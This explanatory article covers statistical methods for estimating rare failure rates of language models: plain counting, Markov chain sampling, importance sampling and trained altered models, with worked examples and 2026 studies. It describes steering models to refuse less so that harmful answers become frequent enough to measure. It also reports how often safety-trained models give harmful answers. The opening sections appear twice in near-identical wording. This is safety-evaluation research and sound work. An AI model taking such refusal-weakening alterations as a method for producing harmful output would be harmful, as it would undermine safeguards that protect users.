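# Estimating Rare AI Failure Rates by Biased Sampling and Reweighting, and the Errors Caused by Hidden Slow Variables

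## What a failure rate is, and why ordinary sampling misses rare failures

Rare-event estimation is the statistical study of outcomes too uncommon to measure by waiting for them. Engineers use it to estimate the risk of structural collapse, banks to estimate the risk of extreme losses, and chemists to estimate how often a molecule changes shape when this happens only once in a very long simulation. In the last few years, researchers have applied the same methods to AI systems, mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. Training has removed much of the bad behaviour from these systems, but it is unclear how much remains. The methods bias the sampling to make failures common, then correct the count to describe the original system. Their best-known weakness, which also comes from molecular simulation, is that a factor can affect the failure, be unaffected by the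 bias, and change so slowly that it hardly varies during sampling.

### Defining the rate

A failure rate is defined only when four things are specified. The first is the system, a particular model with particular settings, since a new version has its own rate. The second is the distribution of inputs, meaning which requests arrive and how often. The third is the randomness in the system's choices as it runs, which can make the same request succeed once and fail the next time. The fourth is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether a run counts as a failure.

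A judge can give either a numerical score or a yes-or-no answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) allows any numerical score with a cut-off. A yes-or-no judge could check whether an agent's commands deleted important data. Moving the cut-off changes the failure rate even if the system stays the same, and the judge's mistakes also affect the measured rate.

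The random choices need more explanation. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the request and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer ends. (Many tests instead take the likeliest token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. That removes the randomness, and with it any chance of seeing what the model does on an unlucky draw.)

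The probability of a whole run is therefore a product. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, …, y_L for the tokens of the answer:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave each token as it came up. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, its probability is 0.009. Long answers, including ordinary, harmless ones, have tiny probabilities. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹. We can therefore infer very little about the failure rate from the low probability of one bad answer. The rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers the judge would flag, and there may be an enormous number of them.

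Nobody can compute that sum directly. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this allows about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of only ten tokens. An evaluator can instead draw runs and look at them. The distribution that the unaltered system draws from is called the target distribution, and the failure rate is the share of its probability that falls on failures.

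### Three rates that share a name

People say "the failure rate" for at least three different quantities.

Yang and colleagues estimate p(x), the probability of failure when the input x is fixed and only the model's random draws differ. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead concerns a probability over a distribution of inputs.

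## What a failure rate is, and why ordinary sampling misses rare failures

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics for outcomes too uncommon to measure by waiting for them. Engineers use it to estimate how often structures collapse, banks how often extreme losses occur, and chemists how often a molecule makes a change of shape that might appear once in a very long simulation. In the last few years researchers have applied the same methods to AI systems, mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. Training has removed much of the bad behaviour from these systems, but how much remains is an open question. The methods bias the sampling to make failures common, then correct the count so that it describes the original system. Their best-known weakness, also found in molecular simulation, is that the estimate can be wrong when a factor affects the failure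 but is not controlled by the bias and hardly changes during sampling.

### Defining the rate

A failure rate is defined only once four things are fixed. The first is the system, meaning a particular model with particular settings, since a new version has its own rate. The second is the distribution of inputs, meaning which requests arrive and how often. The third is the randomness in the system's choices as it runs, which can make the same request succeed once and fail the next time. The fourth is the judge, meaning the rule, classifier or model used to decide whether a run counts as a failure.

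A judge can decide whether an answer is a failure by using a score or a yes-or-no question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) allows any numerical score with a cut-off. A yes-or-no question could be whether an agent's commands deleted important data. Moving the cut-off changes the failure rate even if the system stays the same, and the judge's mistakes also affect the measured rate.

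The random choices need more explanation. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the request and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer ends. (Some tests instead take the likeliest token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. That removes the randomness, and with it any chance of seeing what the model does on an unlucky draw.)

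The probability of a whole run is therefore a product. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, …, y_L for the tokens of the answer:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave each token as it came up. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, its probability is 0.009. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so long answers have tiny probabilities even when they are harmless. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that the judge would flag. There may be an enormous number of these, so we can infer very little about the rate from the low probability of one particular bad answer.

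Nobody can compute that sum directly, because there are too many possible answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers. An evaluator can instead draw runs and examine them. The distribution of runs that the unaltered system produces is the target distribution, and the failure rate is the probability that a run drawn from it is a failure.

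### Three rates that share a name

People say "the failure rate" for at least three different quantities. Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of failure for one fixed input, p(x): the same request over and over, with only the model's random draws differing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals instead with a probability over a distribution of inputs, where the request itself varies. If D(x) is the share of requests that are x, this second rate is the average

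p̄ = Σ D(x) p(x), summed over all inputs x.

An operator usually cares about the number of failures per day, which is p̄ multiplied by the number of uses per day.

The first two can differ greatly. Angell and colleagues took harmful requests from a public test set, had the model Grok-3 reword each one 25 times without any attempt at trickery, and estimated the rate for every wording. For one request to Microsoft's model Phi-4, the estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the worst rewording. The smaller number comes from reweighted samples and is too small to check by plain counting, so its exact size is not very reliable. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers in fewer tries.

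An average failure rate over inputs can depend almost entirely on a few of them. Suppose one request in a thousand has a failure rate of 10⁻³ and all the others have a rate of 10⁻¹². The average is about 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from the one request in a thousand. An evaluator who accurately measured the failure rate p(x) of an ordinary request, and took it as the rate for the whole service, would report 10⁻¹², which is too low by a factor of a million.

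Multiplying p̄ by daily volume gives failures per day only if both use the same unit, such as messages or tasks. If an agent sends fifty messages per task, and each message has an independent 10⁻⁶ chance of failing, each task has about a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a failure.

The expected number of failures also differs from the chance of having any. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day at a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, which produces one failure a day on average. They then treat this average as the chance of at least one failure, an approximation that works only when the average is far below 1. If the requests are independent, the actual chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so more than a third of days have no failures. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure rises to 99.9%.

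A million requests a day is small for a popular service. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ means about 2,500 failures a day. OpenAI put the number of daily messages above 3 billion when the service had about 700 million users, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, which relays CNBC. By the end of July 2026 it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. At a billion uses a day, even a rate of 10⁻⁹ means one failure a day on average. That matters little if the failure is a rude answer, but it might matter a great deal if the failure is a deleted production database.

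### What plain counting costs

The obvious way to measure a rate is to run the system N times, count the failures, and divide. Statisticians call this plain or naive Monte Carlo. It is correct on average for any p, and the trouble lies entirely in the scatter. The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N), and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1−p) / (Np))

For small p, the relative error is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures occur, since harmless runs add very little information. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, which at p = 10⁻⁶ takes about 10⁸ runs. If each run takes a minute, estimating the failure rate for one version of one system takes about 190 years of machine time.

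The margin of error needs to be set relative to the failure rate p, even when p is very small. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, show this with a test planned for a fixed margin of 0.0004, without regard to how small p is. The test needs about 6 million runs, yet if the true rate is 10⁻⁶, the resulting interval stretches from 0 to 0.000401, which is hundreds of times the rate itself. They recommend a margin of between 10% and 50% of p. The table gives the number of runs needed for various targets; the 95% columns follow their formula, and the last row extends it to a rate below the range they studied.

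| True rate | Runs per expected failure | Runs for a 10% standard error | Runs for a 95% interval of ±50% | Runs for a 95% interval of ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10³ | 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ |

The two columns for 10% differ because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, which multiplies the required number of samples by nearly four. Liu and colleagues accept a larger error, suggesting roughly 10⁶ samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁵. That yields about ten failures and a relative error of about 32%, which is enough to estimate the order of magnitude.

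Ordinary sampling can miss rare outputs even when a model takes little compute to run. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) drew 4.2 million completions of 100 tokens each from TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and sorted them into a histogram by how hard they were to read. The extreme ends held only a few samples, and many of the bins there were empty.

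Real tests are usually much smaller. Suppose 10,000 runs contain ten failures, which gives an estimated rate of 10⁻³. The textbook Wald interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, giving 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻³. It treats the scatter as symmetric, which is a poor description when the count is small. The Clopper–Pearson interval is more careful. Its lower limit is the rate at which ten or more failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper limit is the rate at which ten or fewer would. This gives about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (Angell and colleagues use this example, with a slip in the exponent of the upper limit.) Wilson's interval, a common compromise, runs from 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. In all three intervals, the upper limit is three or four times the lower limit.

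If a test finds no failures, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point zero, even though the true failure rate may be higher. A better upper bound is the rate that would make such a result unlikely. At a failure rate of p, all N runs succeed with probability (1−p)^N, and setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about 3/N. For 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴, so at a billion uses a day, the test cannot rule out 300,000 failures daily.

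A system can pass a large test without a failure and still fail often in service. If its true failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per run, it has about a 99% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a failure, but at a billion runs a day in service it would fail about a thousand times a day.

Many safety tests draw fewer than 10,000 samples, taking one or a few answers to each of a large number of different requests. Angell and colleagues measured what this misses, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and five safety-trained open models. With one greedy answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random draws per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less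 safe once the draws passed 1,000 per request.

These percentages are the shares of requests that produced at least one answer judged harmful, so they rise with the number of answers drawn per request. They don't estimate how often users meet a harmful answer. The judge also had 10,000 chances per request to flag a harmless answer by mistake. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat a clean single-answer test as evidence that a failure cannot happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and the arithmetic supports this for any system that is expensive to run.

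### Sampling from somewhere else

We can estimate a rare failure rate with fewer runs by sampling from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, under which failures are common. We then give each failure an importance weight, which is its probability under the target distribution (that of the unaltered system) divided by its probability under the proposal distribution. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs estimates the unaltered system's failure rate.

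Drawing from the altered distribution is easy when the evaluator can produce it by modifying the model, which then writes token by token as before. In other cases the evaluator can only describe the distribution, for example as the original model's probability for each text, scaled up according to how unreadable the text is. The evaluator can then easily calculate how much more probable one text is than another, but has no direct way to generate such texts token by token, because the readability score exists only when a text is complete.

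A Markov chain sampler avoids this problem. It starts from a complete text, proposes a change, accepts or rejects it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. It is called "Markov" because each step depends only on the current text. The standard method, Metropolis–Hastings, sets the acceptance probability so that, over a long run, the chain spends time on each text in proportion to that text's probability under the desired distribution.

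In Dorman and colleagues' version, the proposal cuts the current text at a random point, keeps the part before the cut, and lets the original model write a new ending. Suppose the altered distribution multiplies each text's probability by e^{bs}, where s is the text's difficulty score and b is the strength of the bias. For texts of fixed length, the sampler accepts the new text if its score s′ is at least as high as the old score s. If s′ is lower, the sampler accepts the new text with probability e^{b(s′−s)}, and otherwise keeps the old text and counts it again. With b = 0.5, it accepts a two-point drop about 37% of the time. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model wrote the proposed ending.

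The chain must sometimes accept changes for the worse. If it accepted only improvements, it would end up at a very unusual text and stay there, and its samples would not show how probable the various hard texts are relative to each other.

A drawback of the method is that neighbouring samples resemble each other. The first text may also be quite untypical of the distribution that the evaluator wants, so Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each chain. The relaxation time of a variable is how long its starting value continues to affect it, whether in a sampler or in a system running by itself.

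Variables in the same chain can have very different relaxation times. Suppose the hero in a chain of stories is either a child or an animal, with a one in 10,000 chance at each step of switching to the other. After 1,000 steps, about nine chains in ten have never switched. The influence of the starting hero after t steps is proportional to (1 − 2/10,000)^t. It falls to roughly a third of its initial size after 5,000 steps, which by the usual convention is the hero's relaxation time. A million steps then amount to only about a hundred independent draws of the hero. The readability score in the same chain might relax within twenty steps, and a plot of it would look settled long before the hero first changed.

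Something like this happens in real text. When the sampler rewrites endings, it changes the nth of N tokens in only about n/N of its proposals, so in a text of 100 tokens, about one proposal in twenty changes the fifth token. The rule rejects most of those proposals, because rewriting from so early on discards nearly everything that made the text extreme. The opening of the text therefore relaxes far more slowly than the end. Dorman and colleagues found that under a strong bias, chains often got stuck in highly repetitive text.

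## Sampling from an altered model and reweighting the results

An evaluator who can modify the model can sample from the altered version directly, without a Markov chain. The altered model generates each answer from scratch, so the runs are independent. Weighting these runs to estimate the original model's failure rate is called importance sampling.

### The estimator

For a fixed input, write p(y) for the probability of a run y under the target distribution, q(y) for its probability under the proposal distribution, and p alone for the failure rate. Let Φ(y) be 1 if the judge counts the run as a failure and 0 if not. Then, summing over all possible runs,

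p = Σ p(y) Φ(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × Φ(y)

The second form only multiplies and divides by q(y), but that turns it into an average over runs from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw N runs y₁, …, y_N from the altered model and compute

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

The importance weight w(y) corrects for the alteration. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a certain bad answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment approaches p.

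Weights are easy to compute for language models because both the original and the altered model give a probability for every token of a finished text. The weight of a run is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the altered model's, so small differences compound quickly. For a 100-token answer, the weight is about 1/130 if the altered model makes every token 5% more probable than the original does, and about 170 if it makes every token 5% less probable.

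The estimate is unbiased only if the altered model gives a positive probability to every failure that the original can produce, which is called the support condition. Otherwise, however many runs are made, the estimate converges to the original model's combined probability of only those failures that the altered model can still produce. Language models usually meet the condition automatically because they give every token a positive probability. However, many sampling programs discard the least likely tokens at each step, and doing this with the altered model but not the original breaks the condition. Even when the condition is met, testing can miss failures, since one with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the altered model will almost certainly never be sampled.

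When an evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor, the usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This doesn't work if the proposal produces only failures, because the estimate is then always 1.

### Scarce failures and uneven weights

The best possible proposal produces only failures, and in the same proportions as the original model does:

q*(y) = p(y) Φ(y) / p

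Every run then has a weight of p, the unknown failure rate, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can write this proposal down in practice, because its formula contains p. But it shows that an altered model can fall short by failing too rarely or by producing failures in the wrong proportions.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate along these lines. Let r be the probability that a run of the altered model is a failure, and let q_F(y) = q(y)/r be the distribution of its failures. The weight of a failure is then

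w(y) = (p / r) × q*(y) / q_F(y)

The ratio q*(y)/q_F(y) averages 1 over the altered model's failures. Its variance over those failures is the chi-square divergence, written χ², which is zero only if the proportions are exactly right. The average of w²Φ over all runs is therefore (p²/r)(1 + χ²). Subtracting p² and dividing by N gives

Var(p̂) = (p² / N) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

The first term in the brackets comes from the scarcity of failures, and the second from the spread of their weights. Plain sampling has r = p and χ² = 0, which gives the earlier formula for plain counting. A good alteration makes r much larger without increasing χ². This requires good coverage, which means that the proposal gives adequate probability to every way the failure can happen.

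The effective sample size expresses the spread of the weights as a number of runs. For n weights it is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which equals n if all the weights are the same. Suppose a test finds ten failures, nine with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 91. Their effective sample size is 1.2, because one failure supplies nearly the whole estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version based on the logarithms of the weights, which is less sensitive to a single large one and gives about 1.7 here.

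Over many runs, the squared relative error is close to 1 divided by the effective number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about a hundred effective failures, just as it takes about a hundred observed failures in plain counting.

### One route to failure, then two

Suppose an agent deletes important data only if four independent things go wrong in the same run, each with probability 0.01. The failure rate is 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸, and estimating it to within 10% by plain counting takes about 10¹⁰ runs.

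The evaluator alters the agent so that each of the four steps goes wrong half the time, and changes nothing else. One run in 16 is now a failure, and every failure has the same weight, (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Since the weights are equal, χ² is zero and only the scarcity term remains, which is (1 − 1/16)/(1/16) = 15. A 10% error therefore takes 15/0.1² = 1,500 runs, about 94 of which will be failures. The unaltered agent would need almost seven million times as many runs for the same error.

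Altering the model more strongly seems to work even better. If each step goes wrong 90% of the time, 52 runs are enough. If all four steps always go wrong, every run is a failure with a weight of 10⁻⁸, so one run gives the exact rate.

Now suppose the agent can also delete the data by a second, different route, again with probability 10⁻⁸, and never by both routes at once. The true failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁸. The evaluator does not know about the second route. The altered agent, with the steps at 0.5, takes that route exactly as rarely as the original does, so a failure by that route has a weight of 1.

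The chance that 1,500 runs include even one failure by the second route is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. So in nearly every experiment, the evaluator sees about 94 failures, all by the first route, and reports a rate near 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The true rate is twice the reported one and well outside the interval, yet the weights look perfect because they are all equal.

The estimator is still unbiased because rare, very large overestimates exactly balance the usual underestimates. In about one experiment in 67,000, a failure by the second route occurs and adds 1/1,500 to the estimate, making it more than 30,000 times too high. But an evaluator runs the experiment only once or a few times, so this balance doesn't help in practice.

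The variance formula gives the right answer if it includes the second route. The divergence χ² is then about 1.6 million, and reaching a 10% error takes 2.5 × 10⁹ runs, only half as many as plain counting. The evaluator cannot discover this from the 1,500 runs, because the large term comes entirely from failures that did not occur in them.

### How many runs are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work out the required number of runs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the variance. For a rare failure, this divergence, D, is the average of log(q*(y)/q(y)) over failures, weighted by how often the original model produces each one. They show that roughly e^D runs are required, provided that the logarithm does not vary much from one failure to another.

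More exactly, with e^(D+t) runs the expected relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P

where P is the probability that log(q*(y)/q(y)) exceeds D + t/2 for a failure of the original model. They also prove a bound in the other direction. With far fewer than e^D runs, and under the same proviso, the estimate will probably be well below the true rate. A test that is too small is therefore likely to be falsely reassuring, because it misses the failures with the large weights.

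In the one-route example, e^D is 16, the average number of runs per failure. The theorem's bound is too loose for planning a test. Reducing its first term to 10% requires a t of about 9.2, which multiplies the number of runs by 10,000, to 160,000, although 1,500 would be enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the bounds tight. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that the first term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of runs, while ordinary sampling error shrinks with the square root.

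D is much less sensitive than the variance to a few extremely large weights, because it averages the logarithms of the weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* discusses a case in which the variance is infinite but D is finite. An evaluator who used the variance in that case would conclude that no number of runs was enough.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the rare-event version by estimating the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, using tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and e^D is about 5. The biased coin is an excellent proposal, since by the variance formula about 500 samples give a 10% error, while plain counting would take more than 10¹⁸. Their 2015 text mistakenly puts the probability at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ and the required number of samples at about 1.7 × 10²⁸, which they call impossible.

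The proviso about the logarithms matters in the two-route example. Half of the original agent's failures take the first route, where q*/q is 8, and half take the second, where it is 50 million. Averaging the logarithms gives an e^D of 20,000, but a test of 20,000 runs has only a one in 5,000 chance of including a failure by the second route. The theorem still holds, because P stays at one half until t is above 15, and until then the bound on the relative error is larger than 1, which is too loose to be useful. As *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out, the abstract of the original paper gives only the threshold e^D, while the theorem is more precise. Using the threshold alone would be a serious mistake when a failure has several routes and the proposal covers them unevenly.

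### Choosing among altered models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the five safety-trained models and 313 harmful requests described earlier. They altered each model to refuse less often by shifting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a token. A strength setting controls the size of the shift. A larger shift makes harmful answers more common, but it also makes the wording differ more from the original model's, which makes the weights vary more.

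Two further settings keep the altered model close to the original. The first, α, is the probability that the software draws each token from the original model instead of the altered one. The ratio for one token then cannot exceed 1/α, so the support condition holds. The cap for a whole answer is much weaker because the ratios multiply. With α = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the weight could in principle still reach 10¹⁰⁰.

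An evaluator can instead make the choice once per run, so that a share α of the runs come entirely from the original model. This caps the weight of a whole run at 1/α, which protects the estimate when the proposal makes some failures rarer. It would not fix the two-route test, because the second route already has a weight of 1 there and the original agent takes that route only once in 10⁸ runs.

The second setting switches from the altered model to the original after a fixed number of tokens. After the switch, every ratio is 1, so the weight stops changing. Switching should work best for failures that depend mostly on the opening words, such as agreeing to a request the model should refuse.

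Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose the three settings. This method looks for the proposal with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal one, the same D that appears in the sample-size theorem. Minimising D is equivalent to choosing the settings that give the original model's failures the highest average log-probability, log q(y).

Those failures are too rare to collect directly, so the method uses importance sampling for this step too. It works as follows:

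1. Draw pilot answers from altered models with randomly chosen settings.
2. Have the judge pick out the failures, and weight each one back to the original model.
3. For every candidate combination of settings, compute the weighted sum of log q(y) over these failures.
4. Keep the combination with the highest sum.

The third step takes little compute because it only scores existing texts. Angell and colleagues ran the search on a tenth of the requests and then used a single combination for all of them. In their comparison with other shift strengths, the chosen combination had the lowest error on every model. However, failures absent from the pilot answers have no influence on the choice. If the pilot answers all fail in the same way, the method will find a good proposal for that kind of failure.

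For the main test, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from the altered model and compared the weighted estimates with plain counts from 10,000 answers by the original. Most of the estimates were close to the plain counts. They report that importance sampling matched plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples could estimate a rate of around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain an average of 0.05 failures.

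They also tested two milder failures, flattery and made-up facts, on two of the models. The inputs were 20 harmless but leading questions for each failure, and another language model judged the outputs. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

The comparison on harmful requests leaves out the cases where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues excluded every request for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful, since there was no count to compare with. Going by their figures for requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, roughly 85 of the 313 requests remain for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The lowest remaining plain count is one in 10,000, which is a poor reference because its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

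Leaving out requests with a plain count of zero also biases the comparison. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 draws. If it does, the plain count gives a rate of at least 10⁻⁴, ten times too high, and if it does not, the request is left out. Some of the disagreement at low rates therefore comes from errors in the plain counts. The comparison is much more informative for rates well above 10⁻⁴, because if the altered model missed a way of producing harmful answers, the weighted estimate would fall below the plain count. There is no such check for much smaller estimates, such as those around 10⁻⁷.

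The saving in samples also excludes the work of finding the right shift, searching over the settings, and computing each answer's probability under both models. These steps all require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems often lack.

### Training the altered model

Yang and colleagues tried the cross-entropy method on much rarer events, and it mostly failed. When no run is a failure, the method has to learn from the runs that score highest on some related measure. In one version, 300 rounds of training with importance weights made three test events only 1.4 to 8.8 times more common. For an event with a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, versions that shifted the activations or the output scores found no failures in tens of thousands of training runs. Leaving out the weights made the altered model concentrate on the high-scoring texts it had already seen, and the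 estimates came out far too low. (A simpler search, which tries random shifts and moves towards the best, did bring savings on short outputs.)

Their own method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the altered model by gradient descent, the procedure that language models are normally trained with. It adds a small set of trainable weights to the original model and repeatedly adjusts them to increase

search signal − λ × penalty

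averaged over a fresh batch of the altered model's runs. The search signal is a quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, and that the computer can differentiate. If the failure is that a particular word appears, the signal is the average log-probability that the altered model gives to the word at each position. This gives training a direction even when the word never appears in a batch. The judge alone still decides what counts as a failure, so a crude signal does not change the rate being estimated, although a signal that ignores some routes to the failure can leave them badly covered.

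The penalty limits the spread of the weights. It measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's at each position in a run, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adds up the results. Penalising χ² directly would be less reliable, because χ² depends mostly on failures to which the altered model gives too little probability, which are the least likely to appear in a batch. Its measured value is therefore most misleading when coverage is worst. The chosen penalty is easy to measure because it depends on runs that the altered model produces, but for the same reason it cannot detect a route the model never takes.

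The factor λ sets the balance, and the method adjusts it during training using the effective sample size. When the weights in a batch are more uneven than a set target, λ rises and keeps the altered model closer to the original, and when they are more even, λ falls. The method computes the effective sample size from the weights of the whole batch while fewer than a tenth of the runs are failures, and after that from the weights of the failures only. Once training ends, the evaluator freezes the altered model, draws new runs from it, and applies the ordinary importance sampling formula.

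### Testing against known rates

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of missing reference values by choosing events whose rates they could calculate accurately. Most were of the form "this token appears somewhere in the output". At every position of an ordinary run, the original model gives the token some probability, and adding up these probabilities until the token first appears or the run ends gives an unbiased estimate of the event's rate. Runs in which the token never appears also contribute to the estimate. About a million ordinary runs were enough to measure a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a standard error of 0.74%, even though the event itself would almost certainly not occur in that many runs.

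The full test covered 319 events in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Of these, 246 were single-token events, 63 were cases in which a simple classifier flagged the text as profane, and ten required three tokens together. Only the single-token events reached rates near 10⁻⁹. The reference rates for the profanity events came from directly counting occurrences, and the rarest profanity event occurred at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

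The usual error measure, the average squared relative error (p̂/p − 1)², penalizes large overestimates much more than large underestimates. No underestimate can score worse than 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81. Rare, huge overestimates can dominate the true average and still be absent from any test of reasonable size, as in the two-route example. Yang and colleagues found one event, with a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰, for which their estimates were the worst of all and mostly too low, yet the usual measure showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling. They therefore asked how many runs a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate.

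The table gives results for GPT-2 Small by that standard. Each single-token row gives geometric means over ten events. "Gain with training" compares total computing time, including the time spent training the altered model.

| Event | Output length | True rate | Plain runs | Weighted runs | Gain in runs | Gain with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000× | 1,750× |
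| One token | 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000× | 949× |
| Three tokens in a set order, rarest | 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order, rarest | 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |
| Three tokens in a set order, commonest | 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.017× |
| Three tokens in any order, commonest | 10 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 1.8× | 0.007× |

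For rare single tokens, the full procedure takes far less computing time than plain sampling, even with training included. At 50 tokens, it takes about 37 minutes per event on one graphics processor, against more than 24 days for plain sampling. Over all 80 single-token cases with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, on both models, the median gain with training was 5,670×. But a factor of ten is a loose standard, and the gains in number of runs fell as Yang and colleagues tightened it.

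Training uses 38,400 runs for a single-token event, whether the event is rare or common. For events that happen once in a few hundred runs, plain counting takes far fewer runs. In the set-order tests, the method began to take fewer runs than counting, including training, somewhere between rates of 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. An evaluator who expects a rate above that range would do better to count.

The method was less efficient on events that needed three tokens in any order. The rarest of these took 3.6 times as many weighted runs as the rarest set-order event, even though it was three times as common and should have been easier to estimate. Three tokens can appear in six orders, and the altered model has to produce all of them in roughly the right proportions. This is a milder form of the two-route problem, but the altered model produced all six orders often enough for the estimates to be accurate.

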